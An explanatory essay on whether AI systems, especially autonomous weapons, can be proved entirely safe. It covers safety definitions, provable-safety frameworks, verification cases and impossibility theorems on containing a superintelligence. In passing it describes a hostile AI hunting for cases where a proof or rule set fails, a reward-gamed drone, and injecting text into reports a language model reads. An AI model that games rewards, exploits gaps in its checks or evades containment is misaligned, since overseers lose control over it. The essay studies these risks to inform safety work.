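# Whether AI Systems Can Be Made Entirely Safe, and the Case for Putting Safety Research First in Autonomous Weapons

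## What "entirely safe" and "autonomous weapon" mean

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or aims their makers did not intend. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have long used simple autonomous weapons, such as landmines. Newer ones increasingly contain AI, and governments have argued for more than a decade about how to regulate them.

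Some researchers think that enough work could give AI systems safety guarantees as firm as a mathematical proof, and others think that no such guarantee is possible. They disagree partly because people use the word "safe" for different claims. The word is even harder to define for a weapon, which exists to do harm.

### Three claims under one phrase

Calling an AI system "entirely safe" ordinarily makes an absolute claim, that the system will cause no serious harm under any conditions it may meet. A probabilistic claim is weaker and puts a number on the harm, such as fewer than one death per 100,000 flight hours. A conditional claim is that the system will not break a stated rule as long as a list of stated assumptions holds.

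Engineers call a precise statement of what a system must and must not do a specification. For a drone that must stay inside a fence drawn on a map, the specification is that its position *x(t)* lies inside a region *R* at every moment *t* of the flight. Suppose that the drone flies at no more than 15 metres per second, that it can brake at 5 metres per second squared and then hold its place in any wind up to a stated limit, that its position reading is right to within 3 metres, and that braking starts within 0.2 seconds of the command. The stopping distance is at most *v*²/2*a*, or 22.5 metres. The delay adds up to 3 metres and the position error up to another 3, for a total of 28.5. This proves that, under these assumptions, a controller that brakes whenever the measured distance to the fence falls to 30 metres will never let the drone cross it.

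If there is a farmhouse inside the fence, the drone could bomb it without ever leaving *R*. The conditional claim would then be true and the absolute claim false, because the rule did not prohibit bombing farmhouses. The guarantee can also lapse if an enemy transmits false navigation signals. If the position reading is then wrong by 200 metres, the drone could fly over the fence. The theorem would still be true, because it covered only errors of up to 3 metres.

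So a conditional guarantee amounts to entire safety only if the rule excludes every serious harm and the assumptions hold in all the conditions the system may encounter. Proposals to prove AI systems safe offer conditional guarantees, and the two camps mostly disagree about how close these can come to absolute ones.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a since-replaced draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, also proposed that states keep such weapons within "a defined perimeter" and restrict them to military objects to "minimize the likelihood of harm to civilians". It treated the perimeter as a way to lower a risk, which seems right.

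The probabilistic claim also depends on conditions, though less obviously, because a rate of harm is always an average over some mix of circumstances. A rate measured in summer flights over a training range may not hold over a city in winter under enemy fire. The claim also permits harm. A fleet that flies a million hours a year at just under one death per 100,000 hours would meet the promised rate and still kill nearly ten people a year on average.

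### What engineers mean by "safe"

Engineers rarely claim that a system is entirely safe. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft technical standards, gives the standard definition of safety, which is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity. A tolerable, or acceptable, risk is a level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". IEC's slides (2022) use the shorter wording "freedom from unacceptable risk".

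The drafters knew that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They call this a misunderstanding and recommend avoiding the word where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". They say every product keeps some residual risk after its designers have reduced what they can. The guide mentions absolute safety only as an ideal to balance against what is achievable.

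This definition makes safety depend on a judgement about which risks are tolerable, and that judgement can change while the machine stays the same. If a society tolerated a thousand deaths, the machine that caused them would count as safe, so there is some merit in the objection that the definition avoids the problem. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry on electrical storage systems in the IEC's online vocabulary, includes the note that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". For a weapon, this leaves open who defines it, and the people the weapon endangers normally have no say.

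Some official definitions are stricter. A glossary hosted by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, includes a US definition of safety as freedom from "those conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness" or damage to property or the environment. No loaded weapon could meet this definition if it were taken literally.

### Reliability, security and alignment

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions for a stated time. A guided missile that hits its given coordinates 99 times out of 100 is reliable, but if those coordinates are for the wrong building, it is unsafe for the people who live there. Conversely, a drone that breaks off its attack and lands whenever the target match is doubtful will often fail its mission, but it will hit fewer of the wrong people because it aborts those attacks.

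The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to strengthen the law of armed conflict, treats predictability as a further requirement. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it backed draft UN provisions requiring an autonomous weapon's targeting functions to be both predictable and reliable. A reliable weapon might still be unpredictable if it struck a real military vehicle in nearly every engagement but its user didn't know which vehicle it would strike, or on which road. States removed both words from the final text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

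Security is protection against people who try to make a system fail or take control of it. They may jam its radio link or feed it an adversarial input, which is an image or signal chosen to make it err. Designers of household goods can mostly plan only for what ISO/IEC calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which results from readily predictable human behaviour. A weapon has an opponent who will study it and try things nobody predicted, so an insecure weapon does not stay safe for long. But security alone is not enough, because a drone with an unbreakable radio link can still mistake a bus for a troop carrier and attack it.

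AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the aims its makers intend. Those aims need not be good, so a perfectly aligned weapon will destroy a hospital if the people who build and command it want it destroyed. A misaligned weapon could be fairly harmless. For example, a drone whose developers rewarded hits during training might spend its ammunition on inflatable decoys. The concept hardly applies to a mine, because a pressure plate has no aims.

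### Autonomy as a matter of function

A weapon is autonomous because of what it does, regardless of its shape or sophistication. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, movement, shape, weight, speed or something similar. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalized description such as the radar signature of one type of vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user therefore does not know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

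The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same test. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the department classifies these weapons by the operator's role. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon picks the target, the operator of a human-supervised weapon can watch and stop an attack, and the operator of a fully autonomous weapon does neither. Five examples show where the test is clear and where it is not.

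| Example | What a person chooses | What happens without a person | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Where to lay it | Weight or proximity sets it off | Yes for the ICRC; outside the US directive |
| Ship's automatic gun against missiles | When to switch on automatic mode | Sensor readings trigger fire | Yes in that mode, usually with an operator who can stop it |
| Remotely piloted drone | The target and the moment of attack | Perhaps navigation | No |
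| Drone that homes on its target after launch | Either one particular target, or only a type of target and an area | The final approach, and in the second case the choice of target | Only in the second case |
| Software that lists targets | Which entries to approve | Search and ranking | No for the ICRC, though others want a wider definition |

Homing drones cause the most confusion, because the same drone can count as autonomous or not depending on whether a person or the drone selects the target. If a soldier marks a particular tank and the drone then locks on and follows it, the soldier has selected the target. CFR, the US Council on Foreign Relations, puts even a loitering munition (a drone that circles until the moment to strike) outside the US definition when a person has designated its target. If the soldier instead launches the drone towards a valley with a profile of "tank", the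 drone selects the target. The UN's GGE on LAWS text states explicitly that a weapon is not excluded from the category just because a human set the target's parameters.

These boundaries also affect how many autonomous weapons there seem to be. The ICRC, which counts mines and ships' guns, describes the use of autonomous weapons as a present reality. The Congressional Research Service describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development", but the US scheme excludes mines and puts supervised guns in a separate category. The two organizations therefore disagree less about the facts than they appear to.

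Software that lists targets for a person to approve or reject is a decision-support system. The ICRC leaves such tools outside its definition. In *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the definition to cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons at them when no operator intervenes. That seems a sensible reading of a functional test, since it would be odd to apply the label to the munition when software on a server selected the target. Their definition would still exclude a list that a person really checks. Such a list could still cause harm, and the IEC's slides on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, include decision-support tools "where erroneous results affect safety".

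In July 2026, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) treated the meaning of "autonomous weapon" as unsettled. Six weeks later, on 4 September, the UN expert group adopted a characterization by consensus. It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), doubts that this settles much. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The adopted wording is looser and tests what the combination is capable of, so a sensor somewhere in a network may count as part of an autonomous weapon merely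 because its data could feed an attack.

### What machine learning changes

None of these definitions requires AI. A ship's gun can run on rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as to fire on any object that approaches the ship above a certain speed. Officials sometimes conflate AI and autonomy. A 2021 Pentagon memo referred to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that no policy document had defined that term.

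In machine learning, developers don't write the rule themselves. They give a program many labelled examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. The program may then recognise tanks that no handwritten rule would catch. But the proof about the fence relied on a geometric definition of "inside the region", and there is no comparable formula for "tank" that a proof could start from. Accuracy also depends on how closely the battlefield resembles the examples. Mud or a new coat of paint may be enough to cause a mismatch, which researchers call distribution shift.

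Some components keep learning after activation, so the weapon in the field differs from the one testers examined. The ICRC considers that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, because its user cannot understand or predict what it will do. US policy requires new testing after such a change.

Engineers understand a mine's mechanism completely, but nobody knows who will step on it. Every autonomous weapon has this uncertainty about its surroundings. A learned component adds uncertainty about how the weapon will respond, even when someone knows exactly what is in front of it.

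Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. They probably matter more for planning attacks than for steering munitions, because they accept orders in ordinary words and can carry out a series of steps when connected to other software. An order to stop a column from reaching a bridge leaves open which means are allowed, whereas a target profile at least specifies a shape or a speed. An opponent could also influence a model's output by planting a sentence in the reports it processes.

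It is hard to say how much of this exists in the field. The CSIS paper describes a drone that would receive a goal and choose its own route, target and manner of attack, and states that no one has fielded such end-to-end autonomy. But it later says that Russia already fields "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. These statements seem to conflict unless "fully autonomous" means something less than end-to-end autonomy. The paper also reports that automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine and that most uncrewed systems still depend on a link to a human operator.

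### Safe for whom?

A more general entry in Electropedia, the IEC vocabulary, defines *safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside". For a lift or a power drill, it is clear enough who is outside. But a weapon's surroundings include its operators, their allies, civilians and the enemy, and protecting one group can endanger another.

The gain in safety is most obvious for operators. When a US F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. CSIS uses the case to argue for sending machines forward and pulling people back. Allies may benefit less. If a ship's crew set their gun to fire at anything fast that approaches, they are safer from missiles, but a friendly pilot returning home is in more danger. A stricter setting makes the pilot safer but leaves the crew more exposed to missiles.

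The risk to civilians depends heavily on what the weapon may attack. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, from objects that are military only because of their current use. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilian passengers. An hour after someone activates the weapon, a tank is still a military object, but the bus may have returned to civilian use and look the same to a sensor.

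The weapon is meant to harm enemy soldiers, so an entirely safe weapon would be a contradiction if "no serious harm" included them. "Entirely safe" makes sense only if it describes a weapon that never, under any conditions, harms anyone whom its users may not lawfully attack. That can include enemy soldiers, because the law protects those who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also forbids weapons that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering, and it forbids "no quarter", the refusal to spare survivors. A soldier can become unlawful to attack in the second it takes to drop a rifle, and an entirely safe weapon would have to recognize that change every time. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking these rules.

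## Safety by mathematical proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the boldest case for safe AI. They argue that people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves, because even such a machine cannot "do what is provably impossible". For example, it could never find two even numbers that add up to an odd one. If engineers could make it mathematically impossible for a drone to fire without authorisation, nobody would need to know what the AI on board was trying to do.

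Arithmetic is an easy case, because everyone agrees on what an even number is and nothing outside arithmetic can interfere. But a drone flies through weather and enemy jamming, and someone has to define "authorisation". So the proposal depends on how much of the drone's situation mathematics can describe.

### Code that carries its own proof

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Finding a proof can be extremely hard because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. The proof checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is only about 300 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro base their proposal on this difference. If an AI submits a program with a proof that the program is safe, people can run the checker without having to trust the AI, because even a dishonest AI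 cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker.

The computer scientist George Necula introduced this idea in 1998 under the name proof-carrying code. Its early uses were modest, such as showing that a program never mistakes one type of data for another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to much richer rules, because machine learning can now find proofs too complex for people to find.

An ordinary computer will run code whether or not it comes with a proof, so they add provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices that provably meet a formal specification. Examples are a graphics processor that runs only programs with a valid proof and a lock that opens only for the correct key. A provable contract applies the same check to physical actions, using secure hardware to block any action that does not meet a formal rule. On a drone, the rule might require a commander's digital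 signature and a position outside a forbidden area, and the release circuit would carry no current unless both conditions held. Further rules, which they call meta-contracts, would fix who may change a contract and how. They want this protection on every sensitive device, including military drones and DNA synthesisers.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a neural network, the type of program that machine learning usually produces, would learn how to do a task. Another tool would then translate what it had learned into ordinary code that a proof can handle, and they would deploy that code instead of the network. The translation is probably the most speculative step. It might work for steering a drone, but a network that recognises tanks may not contain any compact rule to extract.

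Their argument that proof is the only route to control relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. According to this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows has a proof from those axioms. A safety property with no proof must therefore fail in at least one of those situations, and a hostile AI may find it. That is a good reason to want proofs when facing an intelligent opponent. However, the theorem is silent on whether the axioms describe the real world. If they are false of it, a property can have a flawless proof and still fail. (Undecidability is a separate worry and does not sink the proposal by itself, because engineers can restrict themselves to programs they designed to be provable.)

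### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) treats the axioms as a separate component. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Ideally, this evidence is a proof that anyone can audit.

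Each component has its own scale of strength.

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Middle | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
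| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: an automated tool that keeps changing the inputs to fool the system | A sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8 the verifier can run for a limited time and report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 9 it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, provided the world model is right, so a strong guarantee can still allow some chance of failure.

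A system can be at the top of one scale and low on another. For example, a project could have a flawless level 10 proof that its drone obeys a level 3 rule, and "proved" would refer only to the level of the proof.

The framework has sensible answers to some obvious difficulties. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the world model can include a set of possible behaviours and the verifier can check the system against all of them. Not every part needs its own specification, either. Engineers cannot define "pedestrian" in terms of camera pixels, but they can specify that the car as a whole must not hit anything. The framework also includes monitors that check for signs that the world model is wrong and hand control to a simpler backup. Such a backup is difficult to design for a car on a motorway, which cannot simply switch off. It is easier for many weapons, because the backup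 can withhold fire, although that would not be safe for a ship under missile attack.

### A drone and a hospital

Suppose an air force bars a drone from releasing a weapon within 500 metres of any hospital on a list. Let *x(t)* be the drone's true position at time *t*, and let *L* be the list of hospital positions. The specification is that if the drone releases a weapon at time *t*, then *x(t)* is at least 500 metres from every position in *L*.

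The world model assumes that the position reading is accurate to within 10 metres, that the drone flies at no more than 50 metres per second, and that at most 0.2 seconds pass between the reading and the release. The drone therefore moves at most 10 metres in that time. The release circuit works only if the measured distance to every listed hospital is at least 520 metres, so the true distance at release is at least 520 − 10 − 10 = 500 metres. The verifier must also show that the software checks every entry in the list and that no other instruction can trigger a release. All of this looks achievable with existing methods.

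False navigation signals defeat this guarantee as they did the one about the fence. If the drone is 100 metres from a listed hospital but its receiver puts it 2 kilometres away, the measured distance passes the check and the weapon hits a ward.

On another day the navigation works perfectly, but doctors moved their patients into a school last week and nobody added the school to *L*. The drone bombs the school from directly overhead and kills the patients. The proof is still correct, and this time the world model's assumptions held and the drone obeyed its specification.

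The rule has another gap because it restricts where the drone is but not where the weapon lands. A glide bomb released 600 metres from a listed hospital can still hit it. To close the gap, the specification would have to cover the point of impact, and the world model would then have to include the weapon's flight and the wind. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that without a world model, a verifier can check only a system's outputs, whereas people usually care about the effects of those outputs.

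These cases lead to a general bound. Suppose that harm occurs on a mission. Either the specification omitted that harm (call this event *S*), or the system broke the specification. If it broke the specification, either the world model was wrong (*M*) or the system failed even though the world model was right (*F*). Harm therefore requires at least one of the three events. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

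*P*(harm) ≤ *P*(*F*) + *P*(*M*) + *P*(*S*).

This holds whether or not the events are independent. The proof limits only *P*(*F*), which is at most the proved failure probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that the proved failure probability is one in a billion per mission, the chance that the world model is wrong is one in a thousand, and the chance that the specification omits a harm that occurs is also one in a thousand. The bound is then 0.000000001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002000001, or about one in 500. A proof that ruled out failure altogether would lower the bound only to 0.002. Telephoning the local clinics every morning to update the list might protect patients more than a better proof would.

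The real risk could be much lower than this upper bound. For example, a false position reading is harmless to patients if there is no hospital nearby. But nobody can prove the two one-in-a-thousand figures the way the one-in-a-billion figure was proved. They are estimates based on experience and judgement, and an enemy can deliberately increase the risks they describe.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a related calculation for the world model alone. If a policy provably meets its specification over *n* steps, and the world model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, then the policy should meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A 20-minute flight at ten steps per second has 12,000 steps. With *ε* at one in a million, the guaranteed probability for the whole flight is about 98.8%. To keep the chance of a model error during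 the flight to one in a thousand, *ε* would have to be about one in 12 million. The calculation doesn't cover harms that the specification omits.

### What people have verified

The best-known success is seL4, a kernel that researchers in Australia verified in 2009. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory and keeps programs apart. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the researchers proved that this code does only what a precise specification allows. So, for example, no input can make the kernel write past the end of a block of memory, a flaw that attackers often exploit. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort behind such systems "gargantuan". The proof originally assumed that the hardware, the compiler and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct.

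The US military research agency DARPA then tried similar methods on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. DARPA hired a team to attack a small quadcopter, and the attackers took control of it. Engineers then rebuilt its software with languages and tools that rule out whole classes of error. On their next attempt, the attackers had six weeks and the full source code but found no way in. HACMS also put seL4 and other verified components on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The attackers started with access to one part of its onboard computer but could not reach the systems that flew the aircraft. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme she directs, Ammann cites the helicopter as evidence that verified components can survive sustained attack on real machines.

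That is impressive, because the attackers were real people trying things the designers had not chosen. It supports the claim that the helicopter's software could keep intruders out of the flight controls, but proving anything about whom a weapon would hit was not a goal of HACMS.

Neural networks are harder to verify, but it is feasible for small ones. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers first stored its advice in a very large table, which engineers then compressed into 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. The inputs describe the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and the outputs are five possible pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". In 2017 a team at Stanford University tested ten properties with an automatic prover. The prover showed, for example, that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another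 aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. It also found inputs that violated some of the other properties, and it ran out of time on some checks.

Those 45 networks have only 13,500 neurons in total, while current language models have billions of adjustable numbers. But a bigger obstacle than size may be defining what to prove. Each ACAS Xu input is a quantity with a clear meaning, so engineers could write "directly ahead and approaching" as a range of angles and speeds. A hospital or a tank in a camera image has no such definition, so even a prover fast enough for a large image-recognition network would have no statement to prove.

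The ACAS Xu proofs also cover only the advice the system gives, not how the aircraft fly in response. Other researchers verified part of a related system, ACAS X, using a model of how the aircraft move, but they assumed that both aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults.

### Whether proofs can reach the physical world

Sceptics cite the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked it with a verification tool that could rule out certain faults in the code but gave no guarantee about the parachute, the terrain or a defective transistor. Sceptics also note that no drone on sale today comes with a proof that it cannot hurt anyone. Such a proof would be worth a great deal of money, so its absence is some evidence that it is very hard to produce. Defenders answer that formal methods stayed rare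 because they needed scarce experts and because software companies could usually fix errors later. They expect AI to make proofs easy to produce at the same time as it makes attacks more dangerous.

Defenders also reply that engineers have always trusted calculations about physical things. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Engineers could translate their design rules into a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check proofs. Anyone could then confirm, without trusting the designer, that a bridge design follows the rules.

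The analogy with bridge design is weaker than it looks, because those rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand. A hostile AI could search for a design that follows every written rule and still falls down. Events that the rules left out can also bring a bridge down. In 2024 a container ship lost power and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the collapse killed six people. Defenders of proof cite the accident as a reason to demand firmer guarantees. It equally shows that a proof can omit an important event, since a flawless proof that the bridge could carry its traffic would not have covered a collision with a ship.

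The next difficulty is complexity. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless seems to require simulating viruses in human bodies over years, and in 2022 researchers could barely simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Defenders reply, fairly, that they want to prove a narrower property, such as that a DNA synthesiser will reject any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a safety authority. This check would require no knowledge of biology.

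This is a good answer, but the proof now guarantees only that the machine obeys the authority, so people's safety depends on whether the authority judged the sequence correctly. The hospital list works the same way. In both cases, the risk has moved from machine failure to *P*(*S*).

A world model must also contain facts that theory cannot supply. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, a drone needs to know who is inside a particular building at a particular time. The researchers propose being cautious about whatever is uncertain and verifying the system against every possibility the evidence leaves open. This could be very restrictive for a weapon, because a drone may never fire if its model allows that a nurse could be in any building. If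 the model excludes that possibility, the guarantee no longer holds when a nurse is there.

They have two further replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. First, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where a regulator can challenge them. That seems right, and it may be the best argument for the framework. Second, if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This reply has some force for scenarios in which a superintelligent machine takes over, but little for accidents, because a drone can bomb a school without an accurate picture of the world.

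Sceptics also ask how anyone can know that a proof about a design applies to a particular machine, which may contain a faulty chip or a hidden back door. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and then erase the device's secret keys, but they list provable tamper detection and provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems. Ammann also considers it an open question how an outsider could trust that a proof belongs to a given system. This would be harder still between rival armies, since neither is likely to let the other take its drones apart.

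Some of the dispute is about how much certainty the proposals promise. Tegmark and Omohundro write of AI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons", which readers could reasonably take as a promise of zero failures. The later framework accepts a bound on the probability of failure. But a 99% guarantee gives little protection if an opponent is searching for the one case in a hundred that fails.

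The objections seem to defeat the claim that proof could make a system entirely safe in the physical world, but they apply much less to narrower uses. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect the early successes to be tools such as geofences and remote kill switches, which would be useful even if the larger plan fails. A release circuit that provably requires a valid signature is worth having on an armed drone, as long as nobody describes the drone as proved safe.

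### How far AI-written proofs have come

Tegmark and Omohundro based their 2023 case partly on the trend in automated theorem proving. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020, and one from Meta reached 82.6% in 2022. They expected AI to transform the field soon, and they were largely right. In November 2025, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean and had solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, AI could prove results beyond competition problems.

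AI has also become much faster at writing the programs that need proofs. Ammann's plan, from May 2026, cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit without human help, a job that would have taken an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit is nearly twice the size of seL4, but the model did not prove it correct. Ammann says that AI now writes software faster than people can verify it, and that proof has historically scaled poorly to larger systems. Her programme is paying teams to find out how large a system AI can help verify, so it is too early to consider that problem solved.

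The case for provable safety assumes that people will be able to get proofs quickly and cheaply once they have a formal specification and world model. All this strengthens that premise, but not the premise that the specification and model are right. If a drone's list of hospitals is empty, an AI could instantly prove that the drone never releases a weapon near a listed hospital, but the proof would not protect any hospital. In the three-part bound, better provers reduce *P*(*F*), which was already a billionth in the illustration.

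AI can help with the other two terms, though less directly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two candidates disagree. An assistant that raised the case of hospitals opened last week would be valuable. But people would still have to decide whether its list of cases was complete, which no proof checker can do. Ammann expects people to check mainly specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs.

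### Why ARIA changed its plan

ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, has backed these ideas with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 framework, designed its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work on systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. A verified "gatekeeper" would check the AI's outputs before they took effect. ARIA hoped the demonstrations would persuade others that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

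In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the plan that would have trained specialised AI to use its verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that AI companies would probably soon produce most of the abilities he had meant to pay for. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have selected none of the teams applying. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the verification tools instead, so the cancellation is not evidence that the mathematics had failed.

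Dalrymple was already talking in November about a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control, but the programme turned fully to cybersecurity only later. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's public page, records that the agency then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than an open chat interface. This made sense only if companies might keep the most dangerous models out of general use, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved that assumption. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

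These reasons concern how companies and governments behave, and they are a setback for the original vision even though no theorem turned out to be false. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs a global standard under which powerful hardware runs only proved code, because proofs cannot restrain an AI that someone else runs on an ordinary computer.

Cybersecurity also suits the method, though ARIA emphasises urgency and quicker feedback in explaining its choice of the field. A firewall deals mostly with other software, so engineers can describe much of its surroundings exactly, and "no entry without valid credentials" is far easier to formalise than "no harm to patients". Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS at DARPA, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA's funding round, open until 1 July 2026, had one track for teams to build and verify security-critical components and another for teams to try to break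 them.

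## What the impossibility theorems prove

The proof for seL4 took years and covers a single program. A tool that could correctly report whether any given program is safe would be far more useful, but a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936 implies that no such tool can exist. Some researchers infer the much stronger claim that nobody can ever prove an advanced AI safe.

### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts to a million, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards without a limit. It can be hard to tell which kind a program is. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture there is no such number, but nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether this short program ever stops.

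The halting problem is to find one procedure that determines whether any given program stops on any given input. Suppose a program *H* does this. Given a program's text and an input, *H* always finishes and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". Because a program is text, it can be its own input. Someone could therefore write a second program, *D*, that reads the text of a program *P* and uses *H* to find out whether *P* stops when given its own text as input. *D* then enters an endless loop if *H* outputs "stops", and stops at once if *H* outputs "runs forever".

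When *D* runs on its own text, it loops forever if *H* outputs "stops" for this case, and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". *H* is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but not one that is right about many of them. Running a program can confirm that it stops, but not that it never stops, because a program that has run for a year may still stop later.

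### From halting to harm

The same limit applies to safety checks, by an argument with four steps.

1. Take any program *P* with its input.
2. Write a new program *Q* that runs *P* in isolation, so that *P* cannot affect anything outside the computer. If *P* stops, *Q* then does something harmful, such as releasing a bomb over a hospital.
3. *Q* is therefore harmful if *P* stops and harmless if *P* runs forever.
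4. Suppose there is a perfect safety checker, and run it on *Q*. If the verdict is "harmful", *P* stops. If the verdict is "safe", *P* runs forever.

The checker would solve the halting problem for every *P*, which is impossible, so no perfect safety checker exists. Because the argument treats harm as a known instruction in the program, it would hold even if someone had found a way to describe harm in the physical world exactly.

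Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Whether a program ever orders a left turn is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is longer than 1,000 lines, because that depends only on its text and can be settled by counting.

The proof is nearly the same. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing visible lacks the property in question, and let *R* be a program that has it. For any program *P*, let *Q* be a program that silently runs *P* and, if *P* stops, behaves exactly like *R*. Then *Q* has the property exactly when *P* stops, so a perfect test for the property would again solve the halting problem. If the do-nothing program has the property, the same argument works with an *R* that lacks it.

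### Containing a superintelligence

The peer-reviewed paper *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reduction to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. It describes a control program that predicts whether the AI would harm people, blocks it if so and lets it run if not. The prediction step would have to be the same perfect safety checker, which cannot work for arbitrary programs. To extend this result to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, is complex enough to include any program. It concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

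The Max Planck Society, the German research organisation that employs two of the researchers, announced the result under a much broader headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The theorem limits prediction, and control does not always need prediction. The paper counts a machine as containable only if the controller stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. A controller that never let the machine act would prevent every harm but fail this definition, as would one that was merely overcautious.

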